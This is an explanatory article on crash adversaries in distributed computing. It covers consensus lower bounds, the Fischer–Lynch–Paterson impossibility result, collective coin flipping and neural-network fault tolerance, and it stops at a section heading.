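# Worst-case crash adversaries that remove the most influential components, from distributed computing to neural networks

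## Crash failures, adversaries and influence

A crash adversary is an imagined opponent that can stop a limited number of a system's components and picks the ones whose loss does the most harm. Computer scientists use it to state, and sometimes prove, how many failures a system can tolerate. The idea comes from distributed computing, the study of machines that work together by exchanging messages. Researchers have since applied it to voting rules, communication networks and artificial neural networks. In each of these fields, the number of components a system can lose depends heavily on whether they fail at random or an adversary chooses them. For example, a network may stay connected after losing half its nodes at random but break apart when an adversary removes a few.

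### Two kinds of failure

A component is any part that can fail on its own, such as a computer (also called a process, node or replica), a voter or a single neuron. It suffers a crash failure when it stops for good and sends nothing more. After a Byzantine failure it keeps sending, but it may send any value, and different values to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease pictured computers as generals camped around an enemy city, some of them traitors. They showed that, with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be guaranteed to settle on the same plan "regardless of what the traitors do" only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

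A Byzantine component can also stop sending messages, so *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2026) treats a crash as a special case of a Byzantine failure. A guarantee that holds for a given number of Byzantine failures therefore also holds for the same number of crashes. A guarantee against crashes does not extend to Byzantine failures, because a protocol designed only for crashes can treat every message as truthful.

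A machine can crash partway through sending a message to everyone, so that some recipients get it and others don't. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) distinguishes two models of this failure. In the milder one, the protocol fixes the order in which messages are sent, and the crash only prevents the remaining ones from going out. In the harsher one, the adversary can choose any subset of the messages to be delivered.

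The adversary has a failure budget, written f (some authors write t), which is the largest number of components it may make fail. Usually every component counts equally, so the most important one uses up no more of the budget than the least important. *The threshold adversary* (2019), on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, describes an alternative familiar from cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin's security assumption limits the adversary to a minority of the total computing power, and proof-of-stake systems limit it to a fraction of the coins. Under these limits, a bigger participant uses up more of the budget.

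### Tolerance means every set

"The system tolerates f failures" means that the system still does its job no matter which components fail, as long as at most f do. An adversary who can choose any of these components to fail represents every possible case. If the adversary cannot break the system, no set of at most f failures can, and a single set that does is enough to refute the claim. In the words of Decentralized Thoughts, protocols in distributed computing "quantify over all possible adversaries".

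In *Improved Communication Complexity of Fault-Tolerant Consensus*, HajiAghayi, Kowalski and Olkowski (2022) study machines that crash by accident rather than through malice, but they let an abstract adversary select which ones crash and when. They describe a run as a game in which the algorithm tries to finish using few resources and the adversary tries to make it use many.

A result by Rodríguez and colleagues gives a simple example of this reasoning. Several machines each hold part of a record, and every surviving machine must learn the whole record. Suppose only three machines hold a certain fact, and the adversary can crash three machines. It crashes all three holders before they send anything. The survivors then receive the same messages as they would if the fact had never existed, so their output is wrong in one of the two cases. If a fourth machine also holds the fact, the attack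 fails because at least one holder survives. With up to f crashes, the task is solvable exactly when at least f + 1 machines hold every fact. With up to f Byzantine failures, the threshold rises to 2f + 1, because f holders may refuse to report a fact and it takes f + 1 matching reports to guarantee that at least one comes from an honest machine.

The adversary always crashes the three holders, while three random crashes among 100 machines would hit exactly those three once in 161,700 tries on average, because there are 161,700 ways to choose three machines from 100.

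The number of sets is also why a "for every" claim usually needs a proof rather than a test. Ten crashes among 100 components can happen in about 17 trillion ways. A proof that a bad case exists may not show how to find it. Aspnes, Dolev and Hendin (2025), in *Obfuscated Consensus*, point this out about a classic theorem from the 1980s. The theorem shows that every deterministic agreement protocol of a certain kind must go wrong in some run, but it gives no efficient procedure for finding that run. They provide such a procedure for one version of the problem. They also argue, on a cryptographic assumption, that a designer can build a protocol for which no adversary can do substantially better than this procedure, even with full access to the program.

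*The disagreement power of an adversary* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Guerraoui, 2011) classifies adversaries that can crash only certain combinations of processes. Such an adversary could model machines that share a power supply and fail together. Letting the adversary crash any set of up to f components requires the fewest assumptions about which components are at risk.

### One crash among ten

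Suppose ten components contribute to a sum. One supplies half the total, and the other nine split the remaining half equally, so each supplies 1/18, or about 5.6%.

If one component crashes at random, each with the same chance, the expected loss is

(1/10 × 50%) + (9/10 × 5.6%) = 5% + 5% = 10% of the total.

An adversary with a budget of one crashes the big component and takes 50%.

The 10% average does not depend on how the shares are distributed, because ten shares that add up to the whole always average a tenth of it. Inequality affects only the worst case, which would also be 10% if the shares were equal. A larger budget narrows the gap somewhat, because the adversary does most of its damage with its first choice. Two random crashes remove 20% on average and the worst two remove 55.6%; for three, the figures are 30% and 61.1%.

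If at least 80% of the sum must survive, any three of the small components can crash without breaking the system, because the loss is only 16.7%. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 84 leave out the big component, so 70% of triple crashes are harmless. In the strict sense, though, the system tolerates no crashes, because losing the big component alone breaks it.

### The case for random failure

Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* that assuming at most f machines fail describes real failures badly. Machines fail at different rates, the rates change with age, and failures cluster around software updates. The assumption also gives no guarantee once more than f machines are down, which can always happen.

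One example is Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement. With three machines it tolerates one crash, since any two can continue. If each machine fails independently with probability 1%, the chance that at least two are up is 0.99³ + 3 × 0.01 × 0.99², or 99.97%. Nine machines that each fail 8% of the time reach the same figure and might cost less, but a designer who counts only tolerated crashes would miss this option.

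The criticism applies mainly to the choice of f, which is always an assumption about how many components will fail, and less to the requirement that the guarantee hold for every set of f failures. The 99.97% holds only if failures are independent, which Frank and colleagues assume for simplicity while insisting that real failures are correlated. A guarantee covering every set of size f holds however failures are correlated, as long as no more than f components fail. The probability is probably more useful to an operator pricing hardware, but it is of little use against an adversary who can choose which components fail.

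Aspnes and Shah, in *Skip Graphs*, studied both random and adversarial failures in skip graphs, which link computers in overlapping chains so that a search needs few hops. In their simulation of 131,072 nodes, nearly all the survivors stayed connected until about two-thirds of the nodes had failed at random. They also proved that an adversary who inspects the links before choosing f nodes to crash can cut off at most a constant times f × log n nodes, where n is the number of nodes in the graph. With the constants in their proof, the limit is roughly 174 nodes per crash at the simulated size, though the true damage may be far smaller. They ran no experiments with such an adversary, explaining that experiments "may not be able to identify the worst-case failure pattern". The same problem affects any experimental test of robustness, because failing to find a damaging attack is only weak evidence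 that none exists.

A good score against adversarial failures does not guarantee a good score against random ones, or the reverse. In *The Effect of Faults on Network Expansion*, Bagchi, Bhargava and colleagues studied expansion, which measures how many outside neighbours every group of nodes has relative to the group's size. High expansion guarantees that a large, well-connected part of the network survives a corresponding number of adversarial failures. Expansion turned out to be a weak guide to random failures, so they introduced a different measure for those.

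### Choosing before the run or during it

A non-adaptive adversary, sometimes called static or oblivious, must choose its victims before the run begins. It knows the algorithm but cannot react to anything that happens during the run. This is a reasonable model of faults already present when the system starts.

An adaptive adversary chooses which components to crash during the run, based on what it observes. Kowalski and Mirek (2019), in *On the complexity of fault-tolerant consensus*, regard its strongest form as a model of attacks rather than ordinary breakdowns. They also study a compromise in which the adversary must name in advance the f components that may crash, but can choose when each one does.

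An adversary gains nothing by watching a deterministic algorithm, one that makes no random choices, because it can simulate the whole run beforehand and choose the same victims. Watching can help when the algorithm makes random choices. The thesis *Multi-party Quantum Computation* gives the standard illustration, in which the participants elect a small group to decide on their behalf, and an adaptive adversary waits for the election and then attacks the group's members. Suppose 1,000 machines draw a committee of ten at random, and the adversary can remove ten machines. An adaptive adversary removes the whole committee with certainty, while one that chose its victims beforehand has less than one chance in 10²³ of doing so.

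Systems with a leader face this problem. Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderless*, consider an adversary that crashes the current leader, lets it recover, and then crashes its replacement. (These crashes are temporary, unlike crash failures in the strict sense.) Rotating the leadership doesn't help if the adversary can follow the rotation. In their protocol, several leaders make proposals at once and the machines vote on the proposals they have received. A random draw reveals which leader takes priority only after the vote. If there are two leaders, both honest at the start, and the adversary can crash only one, it must choose before it knows which one will take priority, so the round succeeds at least half the time.

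### What makes a component influential

Influence means how much the outcome depends on one component. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the right one depends on the system.

- Where components add up to a total, the natural measure is weight: the share of the sum that a component supplies, as in the example of the ten.
- In a vote, it is the chance that a voter decides the result, meaning that the others split in such a way that this one vote settles it.
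- In a network, the simplest measure is a node's number of links. *Towards Attack-Tolerant Networks* (2017) describes what follows when a few hubs hold a large part of the links: random failures mostly hit poorly connected nodes and do little, while an adversary goes for the hubs and removes many links with each crash.
- The most direct measure is the damage when a component is removed. For trained neural networks the name for this test is ablation: set a unit or a weight to zero and see what the network can no longer do.

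A component's weight and links can be read off a description of the system, but measuring the damage from its removal usually requires running the system. That damage also depends on which other components are missing. In the sum of ten, losses add, so the adversary ranks the components by share and works down from the top. But when two components back each other up, removing either one does nothing and removing both is fatal, so a ranking by single removals puts the most damaging pair at the bottom.

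### Neural networks as systems of components

An artificial neural network turns input numbers into output numbers using many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ outputs y = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where φ is the activation function. One common choice, the sigmoid, maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. The neurons form layers, and in a feed-forward network each layer sends its outputs only to the next one. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples.

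A language model is a large neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. It writes by picking one of these according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, treat a feed-forward network as a distributed system in which neurons are the machines and connections are the message channels. A crashed neuron counts as sending 0, and a Byzantine neuron may send any value. The network tolerates a given number of failures if its output stays within the permitted error for every input and every subset of failed neurons of that size. They note that neuron failures are "weighted", unlike process crashes in ordinary distributed computing, which are all equally bad. In the worst case behind their 2017 bound, the adversary kills the neurons with the largest weights.

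That adversary also chooses an input on which those neurons were sending values close to their maximum. When a neuron crashes, the sum loses the neuron's weight multiplied by the value it would have sent. A neuron with a weight of 10 that was about to send 0.01 takes away 0.1, less than a neuron with a weight of 1 that was about to send 0.9. Weights can also be negative, so two losses may partly cancel. A large weight therefore indicates how much damage a crash could do on some input, but is a much weaker guide to the damage on inputs the network actually receives.

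## The 1980s: crashing one process per round to delay agreement

Computers that share work often have to settle on one value. Machines that each store part of a database, for instance, must all install a transaction or all discard it, or their records will contradict each other. Researchers call the general task consensus. Each process starts with an input, such as 0 or 1, and a protocol solves the problem if it meets three conditions:

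- Agreement: all processes that don't crash decide on the same value.
- Validity: if all processes start with the same value, they decide on that value.
- Termination: every process that doesn't crash eventually decides.

Validity rules out the trivial protocol that ignores the inputs and always picks 0.

In the synchronous model, processes work in rounds. In each round, every process sends messages, receives those the others sent in that round, and updates its state. The adversary chooses which processes crash and which of their last messages arrive. Delivering only some of these messages is its main way to delay agreement.

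### Repeating for f + 1 rounds

The simplest protocol takes one round. Every process sends its input to all the others and then decides on the smallest value it holds. In *Consensus II*, Kuhn shows how one crash can prevent agreement. Five processes start with the values 0 to 4, and the one holding 0 crashes after its message has reached only two of the other four. Those two decide on 0, and the remaining two decide on 1.

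The remedy is to repeat the exchange. Aspnes's *Synchronous agreement* credits one such protocol to Dolev and Strong. Each process keeps a set of the inputs it has received. Every round, it sends the whole set to everyone and adds whatever arrives. After f + 1 rounds, it applies a fixed rule to its set, such as picking the smallest value.

The adversary has only f crashes to spread over f + 1 rounds, so at least one round passes without a crash. In that round every live process sends its set to every other live process, and they all end up with the same set. Their sets stay the same after that, because later messages contain only values that everyone already has. The processes run all f + 1 rounds because they don't know in advance which one will be free of crashes.

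### Two crashes among four processes

Suppose processes A, B, C and D run this protocol with f = 2. A starts with 0 and the others with 1, so only A's message can change anyone's decision.

In round 1 the adversary crashes A and lets A's message reach only B. B is now the only live process that holds the 0. In round 2 B sends its set to C and D, but the adversary crashes B partway through, so only C receives the set.

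| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 1 | crashed | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 2 | crashed | crashed | 0, 1 | 1 |
| After round 3 | crashed | crashed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

If the protocol stopped after two rounds, C would decide on 0 and D on 1. In round 3 the adversary has no crashes left, so C's message reaches D and both decide on 0.

The lecture slides *Consensus and Reliable Broadcast* call it a "dangerous chain" when a value travels in this way through a line of crashing processes to a single survivor. Each step requires one crash, so an adversary with f crashes can keep a value from some survivor for f rounds, but no longer.

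With one crash in each of the first two rounds, there are 384 combinations of victims and delivered messages (4 × 8 in the first round, multiplied by 3 × 4 in the second). Only six of them leave the survivors in disagreement after round 2, so a combination chosen at random would succeed with probability 1/64. In all six, A crashes after reaching exactly one process, and that process crashes in the next round after reaching exactly one of the other two.

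The attack fails if B crashes in round 2 without reaching anyone, because C and D then both hold only 1 and agree. The adversary needs B's message to reach only one of them. Crashing C instead of B also fails, because B then delivers the 0 to D. So does using both crashes in the same round, because the other round is then free of crashes. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) likewise concludes that, to create a long run of any protocol, the adversary must crash one process per round.

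### Why no protocol can guarantee a decision in f rounds

This run defeats one particular protocol when that protocol stops a round early. The lower bound shows that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that everyone decides within f rounds if f is at most n − 2, where n is the number of processes.

In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989), Nancy Lynch recalls thinking that Leslie Lamport's early agreement algorithms ran too long. She and Michael Fischer spent several days alternating between trying to design a faster algorithm and trying to prove that none existed, until one of their counterexamples became a proof. *A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency* (Fischer and Lynch, 1982) presented the result for Byzantine failures, and several researchers then extended it to crashes. The extension is stronger because an adversary limited to crashes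 has much less power but can still force f + 1 rounds.

*A Simple Bivalency Proof that t-Resilient Consensus Requires t + 1 Rounds* (Aguilera and Toueg, 1999) later gave a shorter argument, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Distributed Algorithms* (2009) sets out in full. A situation is open (bivalent) if the adversary can still bring about either decision, and settled (univalent) if only one decision remains possible. The proof assumes that some protocol always decides by the end of round f, and lets the adversary crash at most one process per round.

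1. Some starting situation is open. When all inputs are 0 the decision must be 0, and when all are 1 it must be 1. Change the inputs from 0 to 1, one process at a time. If every start were settled, the decision would flip at some single change, say in the input of process i. But the adversary can crash i before it sends anything. The other processes then receive the same messages whichever input i had, so they decide the same way in both cases, which is a contradiction.

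2. The adversary can keep the situation open until the end of round f − 1. Suppose the situation is open now, but every possible next round settles it: on 1 if nobody crashes, and on 0 if process i crashes and certain messages go missing. Restore those messages one at a time. If restoring the message to process j switches the outcome to 1, the adversary can crash j at the start of the following round, before j passes anything on. The survivors then receive the same messages with or without the restored one, so the outcome can't depend on it. If no restored message switches the outcome, the only remaining difference is whether i crashes after sending everything. The adversary can remove that difference too, by crashing i at the start of the following round.

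3. Round f then ends in disagreement. Suppose everyone decides on 1 if nobody crashes in this round, while a certain crash of process i makes all the survivors decide on 0. The adversary carries out that crash but makes sure that i's message reaches one survivor, j. Process j has now received exactly what it would have received without a crash, so it decides on 1. Another survivor, k, has received exactly what it did in the original crash, and decides on 0.

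The last step needs two survivors, which is why f must be at most n − 2. Aspnes points out that with only f + 1 processes, f rounds are enough. Either at most f − 1 processes crash, so at least one of the f rounds has no crashes, or only one process survives and agreement is trivial.

The bound applies only to the worst run. The MIT course describes a protocol that finishes within f′ + 2 rounds when f′ processes actually crash, and never takes more than f + 1. A version built to tolerate ten crashes finishes in two rounds if none occur, so the adversary has to crash processes to cause any delay. The theorem also doesn't give the probability of the worst run, and protocols that make random choices can make it very unlikely.

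### One possible crash without a time limit

Synchronous rounds let a process detect a crash, because a message that hasn't arrived by the end of its round will never arrive. In an asynchronous system, messages can take arbitrarily long and processes have no common clock, so other processes can't tell a crashed process from a slow one. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in such a system if even one process may crash.

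Their other assumptions favour the protocol. Every message eventually arrives intact if its recipient is still running. A process can send a message to everyone in a single step, so the adversary cannot crash it after only some of the copies have been sent. Only one process must eventually decide. The adversary controls little more than the order of events and the length of delays.

The key part of the proof considers a situation where the outcome is still open and a message m is waiting for a process p. The adversary can't withhold m forever, but Fischer and colleagues showed that it can always deliver m at a moment that leaves the outcome open. Suppose instead that delivering m always settled the outcome, on 0 at some moments and on 1 at others. Then there would be two moments, separated by a single step s, such that delivering m before s settles the outcome on 0 and delivering it after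 s settles it on 1.

If a process other than p takes step s, the two events happen at different processes, so both orders lead to the same state. That state can't be settled on both 0 and 1.

So p itself must take step s, and the outcome depends on whether p first takes s or receives m. The adversary now pauses p. The other processes cannot tell whether p has crashed, and since the protocol must survive one crash, they have to decide without it. If they decide on 0, p resumes, takes step s and then receives m, which settles the outcome on 1. If they decide on 1, p resumes and receives m first, which settles the outcome on 0. In both cases the outcome contradicts the decision the others have already made.

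The adversary can repeat this forever. It goes through the processes in turn, delivers the oldest message waiting for each, and keeps the outcome open every time. In the resulting run, no process crashes and every message arrives. The adversary still succeeds because a process could crash, so the protocol must be able to decide without any given process.

Lynch prefers a later version of the proof that identifies the component whose failure blocks agreement. Any asynchronous protocol that works when no process fails, and whose outcome isn't fixed at the start, can reach a point where a single process, which she calls a decider, can settle the decision either way by itself. If the decider stops at that point, the others can't safely decide.

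Whether agreement can be guaranteed depends on when processes crash. Fischer and colleagues also gave an asynchronous protocol that always reaches agreement when some processes are dead from the start, provided that more than half are alive and none dies later. Five processes can therefore reach agreement even if two never start, but the guarantee is lost if even one may stop at any moment.

They called for more realistic assumptions about timing, or for weaker requirements such as deciding with probability 1, rather than concluding that real systems can't agree. Lynch reports that the theorem showed one group of system designers that a guarantee they thought their system gave was impossible. They kept the project and made their claims about it more precise.

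The two results are closely related. Decentralized Thoughts (2024) gives one proof for both the asynchronous theorem and a synchronous system with a single "mobile" crash, a failure that can move to a different process each round. The adversary can delay the decision forever because a mobile crash never uses up its budget. If crashes are permanent, a budget of f runs out, so the adversary can delay a synchronous protocol for only f rounds.

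### Position instead of weight

In the run with four processes, influence comes from a process's position in the run, since all four execute the same code and none has more votes or weight than another. A matters in round 1 because it alone holds a 0. If D had started with the 0, D would have been the first victim. Each crash also helps determine where influence goes next. B becomes important only when the adversary lets A's last message reach it. If that message had gone to C, the second crash would have had to hit C.

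The standard textbook proof also treats all processes alike. In *Distributed Algorithms*, Lynch (1996) proves the f + 1 bound with a chain of runs, an older method that Aspnes and the MIT course also use. The first run has only 0s as inputs and must end in 0, and the last has only 1s and must end in 1. Each run differs so little from the next that some surviving process receives the same messages in both, which means the decision cannot change along the chain.

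Most of the steps in the proof serve to hide a change. Take four processes, two rounds and f = 2, and suppose the proof has to remove the message that process 1 sends to process 2 in round 1. Process 2 would tell every other process in round 2 that the message was missing. The proof therefore crashes process 2 first and removes its round-2 messages one by one. It then removes process 1's message and restores process 2's messages one by one. The proof has to change every process's input from 0 to 1, so it crashes each process in turn.

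El Mhamdi and Guerraoui cite this book when they say that their adversary, which kills "key neurons", follows "the tradition in distributed computing". That tradition does require a guarantee to hold whichever components crash. But the processes in Lynch's proof have no weights, so the idea that the heaviest component is the key one is their addition. The f + 1 bound also relies on a crashing process's last message reaching some recipients and missing others. This can't happen in their neural network model, where a crashed neuron counts as 0 for every neuron it feeds. The closest equivalent in that model is the failure of individual connections, which they treat separately.

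## Influence over a joint coin flip and the adaptive adversary, 1985 to 2024

If the processes flip coins, the adversary can no longer plan a whole run in advance. Coins help most when all the processes see the same flip. When a vote is too close for any process to decide safely, they can all adopt the result of one shared flip. They then hold the same value and can decide soon afterwards. Ben-Or states in the lecture slides *Byzantine Agreement* that if each attempt at a shared coin succeeds with probability p, agreement takes on the order of 1/p rounds on average.

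But the adversary can attack the process that flips the coin. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, asked how a group can produce one nearly fair bit when some members are "unfair players". The parties have no secrets, every message goes to everyone, and the adversary has unlimited computing power, so cryptography doesn't help. Corrupting a party causes a Byzantine failure, which means the adversary chooses that party's votes.

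In the simplest protocols each party broadcasts one random bit, and a fixed rule turns all the bits into a result.

### The chance of deciding the result

A party's influence is the probability that its vote decides the result when everyone else votes at random. Ben-Or and Linial linked this to the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory.

A dictator has influence 1, and everyone else has 0. In a majority vote among 101 parties, one vote matters only if the other 100 split 50–50. That happens in C(100, 50) of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, so each party's influence is about 0.08. With n voters it is roughly 0.8/√n, so having a hundred times as many voters reduces it only tenfold.

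A rule that treats all parties alike can still give each of them high influence. Suppose the result is 1 when an odd number of parties vote 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing any single vote always changes the result, so every party has influence 1, and whoever votes last controls the coin.

Some rules give each voter less influence than majority does. With 729 voters, a majority vote gives each an influence of about 0.03. Another rule divides the voters into groups of three, takes the majority in each group, and then groups the results in threes again, for six levels in all. A vote decides its own group's result half the time, when the other two members disagree, and the same must happen at all six levels for it to decide the outcome. Its influence is therefore (1/2)⁶, or about 0.016. Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, credit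 Ben-Or and Linial with a protocol that withstands about n^0.63 corruptions if the adversary chooses which parties to corrupt in advance, compared with about √n for majority. For 10,000 parties, that is roughly 330 instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

### Corrupting the most influential party first

Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that under any fair rule for combining single-bit votes from n parties, at least one party has an influence of order (log n)/n or more, as Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026) recount in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*.

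A simple attack follows for rules in which changing a vote from 0 to 1 never changes the result from 1 to 0. The adversary takes the most influential party and makes it vote 1. The party would have voted 1 half the time anyway, so the probability that the result is 1 rises by half the party's influence. The adversary then recalculates everyone's influence, takes the most influential remaining party, and repeats the process. After on the order of n/log n steps, the result is almost certain to be 1. Targeting the most influential component provably works here, provided the adversary recalculates after each choice.

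The same method fails when parties may send longer messages. In 1992 Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Katznelson and Linial extended the theorem about a single influential party to messages of any length, and stated that applying it repeatedly would again produce a small controlling group. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in [0,1]ⁿ via the Junta Theorem*, recalls realising, while preparing to present that paper as a first-year graduate student, that an example in it refuted the statement.

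In one version of the example, each of n parties sends a random number from 0 to n − 1, and the result is 1 if nobody sends a 0, which happens about 37% of the time. Each party can decide the result whenever nobody else has sent a 0, so each has a very large influence, also about 37%. Almost all of this influence is toward 0, which the 37% figure doesn't show. One corrupt party can force the result to 0 by sending a 0. To force a 1, the adversary has to prevent every other party from sending a 0. Haitner and Karidi-Heller calculate, for essentially the same rule, that even n/2 corruptions raise the probability of a 1 only to about 61%.

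Friedgut conjectured in 2004 that some small group can always force at least one of the two results. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this in September 2026. They showed that in any one-round protocol, whatever the length of its messages, the adversary can choose in advance a group of order n/√(log n) that forces some result with probability close to 1. Within weeks, Friedgut published a shorter proof that reduces the group to order n/log n, the same as for single-bit messages. The AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra generated the proof after Friedgut suggested which mathematical tools to try.

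Longer messages therefore offer little protection in a single round, but additional rounds help a great deal if the adversary must choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts. Haitner and Karidi-Heller cite a protocol by Boppana and Narayanan that withstands any fixed fraction of corrupt parties below one half. Protocols of this kind elect a nearly random leader, who then flips the coin. An adaptive adversary can corrupt the leader after the election, so Ben-Or's slides describe this approach as "useless in the adaptive setting".

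### How majority holds up

A majority vote has no leader to attack. If n = 10,000 parties each vote 0 or 1 at random, the votes mostly cancel, and the margin between 1s and 0s is typically about √n = 100 in either direction.

Suppose an adversary that wants a 0 can see all the votes before changing any. Each vote it changes from 1 to 0 lowers the margin by 2, so 50 corruptions overturn any lead for 1 of less than 100. The adversary fails about 16% of the time, when the lead is larger than that. With 150 corruptions it fails only about 0.1% of the time. Majority therefore tolerates about √n/2 corruptions, but with a small multiple of √n the adversary can almost always force a 0.

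Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025), in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary*, prove the positive half of this for a harder case, in which corrupt parties can also send different votes to different recipients. If at most ½√n parties are corrupt, the honest votes still outweigh theirs in either direction with constant probability, and then everyone sees the same result.

This adversary reacts to votes that parties are about to cast. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park (2015), in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, call it strongly adaptive. The ordinary adaptive adversary sees only what earlier speakers have said, and must corrupt a party before knowing how it would have voted. Half its corruptions therefore go to parties that would have voted its way anyway, so it needs about twice as many to have the same effect on a majority vote.

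### Why no protocol does much better

Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no protocol can withstand many more adaptive corruptions than the majority protocol does. The proof took 35 years, and most of the steps toward it removed a restriction on how parties may speak. Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks (1989) proved the conjecture for protocols in which each party sends a single bit. Goldwasser and colleagues extended it to one-round protocols with messages of any length, but only for a strongly adaptive adversary or for protocols that treat all parties alike. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz (2018) needed neither condition for protocols in which each party speaks once. Haitner and Karidi-Heller covered protocols with any number of rounds, in which parties may speak as often as they like. These later results hold up to factors that are powers of log n.

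The √n comes from how much each message changes the chance that the result will be 1, given everything said so far. This chance starts at 1/2, jumps up or down with each message, and ends at 0 or 1. In an honest run the jumps average zero, but their squares add up to 1/4 on average, the variance of a fair bit. If n messages contribute equally, each jump is about 1/(2√n). An adversary that turns about √n of them in its favour therefore shifts the chance by about 1/2, roughly enough to move it from its starting value to 0 or 1.

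A protocol designer could try to resist attack by making the jumps unequal or by letting each party speak many times. Pushing every message as hard as possible then produces runs so unlike honest ones that they are very hard to analyse. Haitner and Karidi-Heller use a gentler attack. When every party speaks once, their adversary corrupts the next speaker with a probability proportional to the typical size of the jump its message will cause, subject to a minimum. It then makes favourable messages more likely, rather than always picking the best one. The attacked run stays close enough to an honest one for the same mathematics to apply to both. In a majority vote, where every party matters equally, the attack amounts to making a random set of parties vote 1.

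The theorem has two limits. The adversary can force one of the two results, but not always the one it would prefer, as the rule about sending a 0 shows. And its chance of failure is bounded only by 1/log log n, which shrinks very slowly. For a million parties, the bound is still 0.38 with natural logarithms. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of corruptions must grow with n, but gives only a weak guarantee for a vote of realistic size.

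### Hiding a vote instead of changing it

A crash removes a vote, which is weaker than changing it. Suppose 101 parties vote 53 to 48 for 1. Corrupting three of the 53 changes the result to 50 to 51. An adversary limited to crashes has to silence six of the 53 to get 47 to 48, because each crash takes a vote from one side without adding it to the other.

To bias the coin by hiding votes, the adversary must also know the votes before it hides them. If it crashes a party before that party flips its coin, the remaining votes are as fair as before. Corrupting a party helps the adversary even if it chooses the party blindly, because it can still choose that party's vote.

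The rule also has to specify how to treat missing votes. If it counts them as 0, the adversary can push the result to 0 by hiding 1s, but it can never turn a 0 into a 1, because hiding a 0 changes nothing. This leaves open whether a different rule could block both directions.

Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or (1998), in *Tight lower bound for randomized synchronous consensus*, rely on the fact that no rule can. Consider a one-round game in which n parties each draw a random value of any length. The adversary sees all the values and hides some of them, and the rule turns the rest into a 0 or a 1. If the adversary may hide a number of values of order √(n log n), it can force at least one of the results with probability 1 − 1/n or better. The argument is by contradiction:

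1. Call a draw 0-proof if no permitted hiding produces a 0, and 1-proof if none produces a 1. If the claim is false, a random draw is 0-proof with probability above 1/n, and 1-proof with probability above 1/n.

2. When n is large, most draws lie close to any set that isn't extremely unlikely. For n = 10,000, a standard inequality shows that more than half of all draws become 0-proof after changing at most about 275 of their values. The same goes for 1-proof. Two majorities must overlap, so there is a draw x within 275 changes of some 0-proof draw and also within 275 changes of some 1-proof draw.

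3. Hide every value in which x differs from either of these two draws. This takes at most about 550 hidings. Suppose the rule now gives 0. The 0-proof draw looks exactly like x once the same positions are hidden, so the rule gives 0 there too, which contradicts its being 0-proof. If the rule gives 1, the 1-proof draw leads to the same contradiction.

Under any rule, 550 crashes among 10,000 parties are enough to force some result 99.99% of the time. Like the deterministic proofs, the argument relies on two different situations that look identical to the surviving parties.

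### Sixteen rounds instead of 5,001

In every round of an agreement protocol, the adversary plays a new game of this kind. Efron (2026), in *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary*, describes how Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or chain the games together. In the deterministic proof, a situation was either open or settled. With coin flips, there are four possibilities, because the adversary may be able to make a decision very likely for 0 only, for 1 only, for both, or for neither.

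1. If it can do so for both, the older argument still works, and the adversary reaches a similar situation in the next round with at most one crash.

2. If it can do so for neither, the processes flip their coins for the next round. The adversary looks at the flips before any messages arrive, and treats the kind of situation that comes next as the result of a one-round game. The game now has a few possible results instead of two, which raises the cost only by a constant factor.

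3. The adversary can force one of these results almost surely. It can't be "0 is very likely", because then the adversary could have made 0 very likely from the start, and by assumption it couldn't. The same reasoning rules out 1. So whatever it can force leaves the decision unsettled.

4. This costs on the order of √(n log n) crashes. The adversary repeats it in each round until its budget runs out.

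The adversary needs the factor log n under the root because it must succeed in many rounds in a row. With only √n crashes per round, it would succeed in each round with some constant probability, so a long run of successes would be unlikely. The extra crashes reduce the chance of failure in each round to about 1/n.

A budget of f crashes therefore lasts about f/√(n log n) rounds. Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or also gave a protocol that matches this bound up to a constant factor, so the number of rounds needed is Θ(f/√(n log n)). In the general design, described in Ben-Or's slides, every process broadcasts its current value and counts the values it receives. If one value has an overwhelming majority, the process decides on it. If the lead is smaller but still clear, the process switches to the leading value, and if the count is close, it flips a coin. To keep the processes flipping, the adversary has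 to cancel any lead the coins produce.

For n = 10,000 processes and f = 5,000 crashes, √(n ln n) is about 303, so the expected number of rounds is of order 16, constants aside. A deterministic protocol needs 5,001. With a million processes and half a million crashes, the randomized figure is about 135 and the deterministic one is 500,001. Randomized protocols need far fewer rounds, but the number still grows with the system, and Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or concluded that only restrictions on the adversary's power could allow a constant number.

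No process in this attack is special before the coins are flipped. The adversary crashes the processes whose flips would have changed the outcome of the count, and these may be entirely different processes in the next round.

### What the adversary has to know

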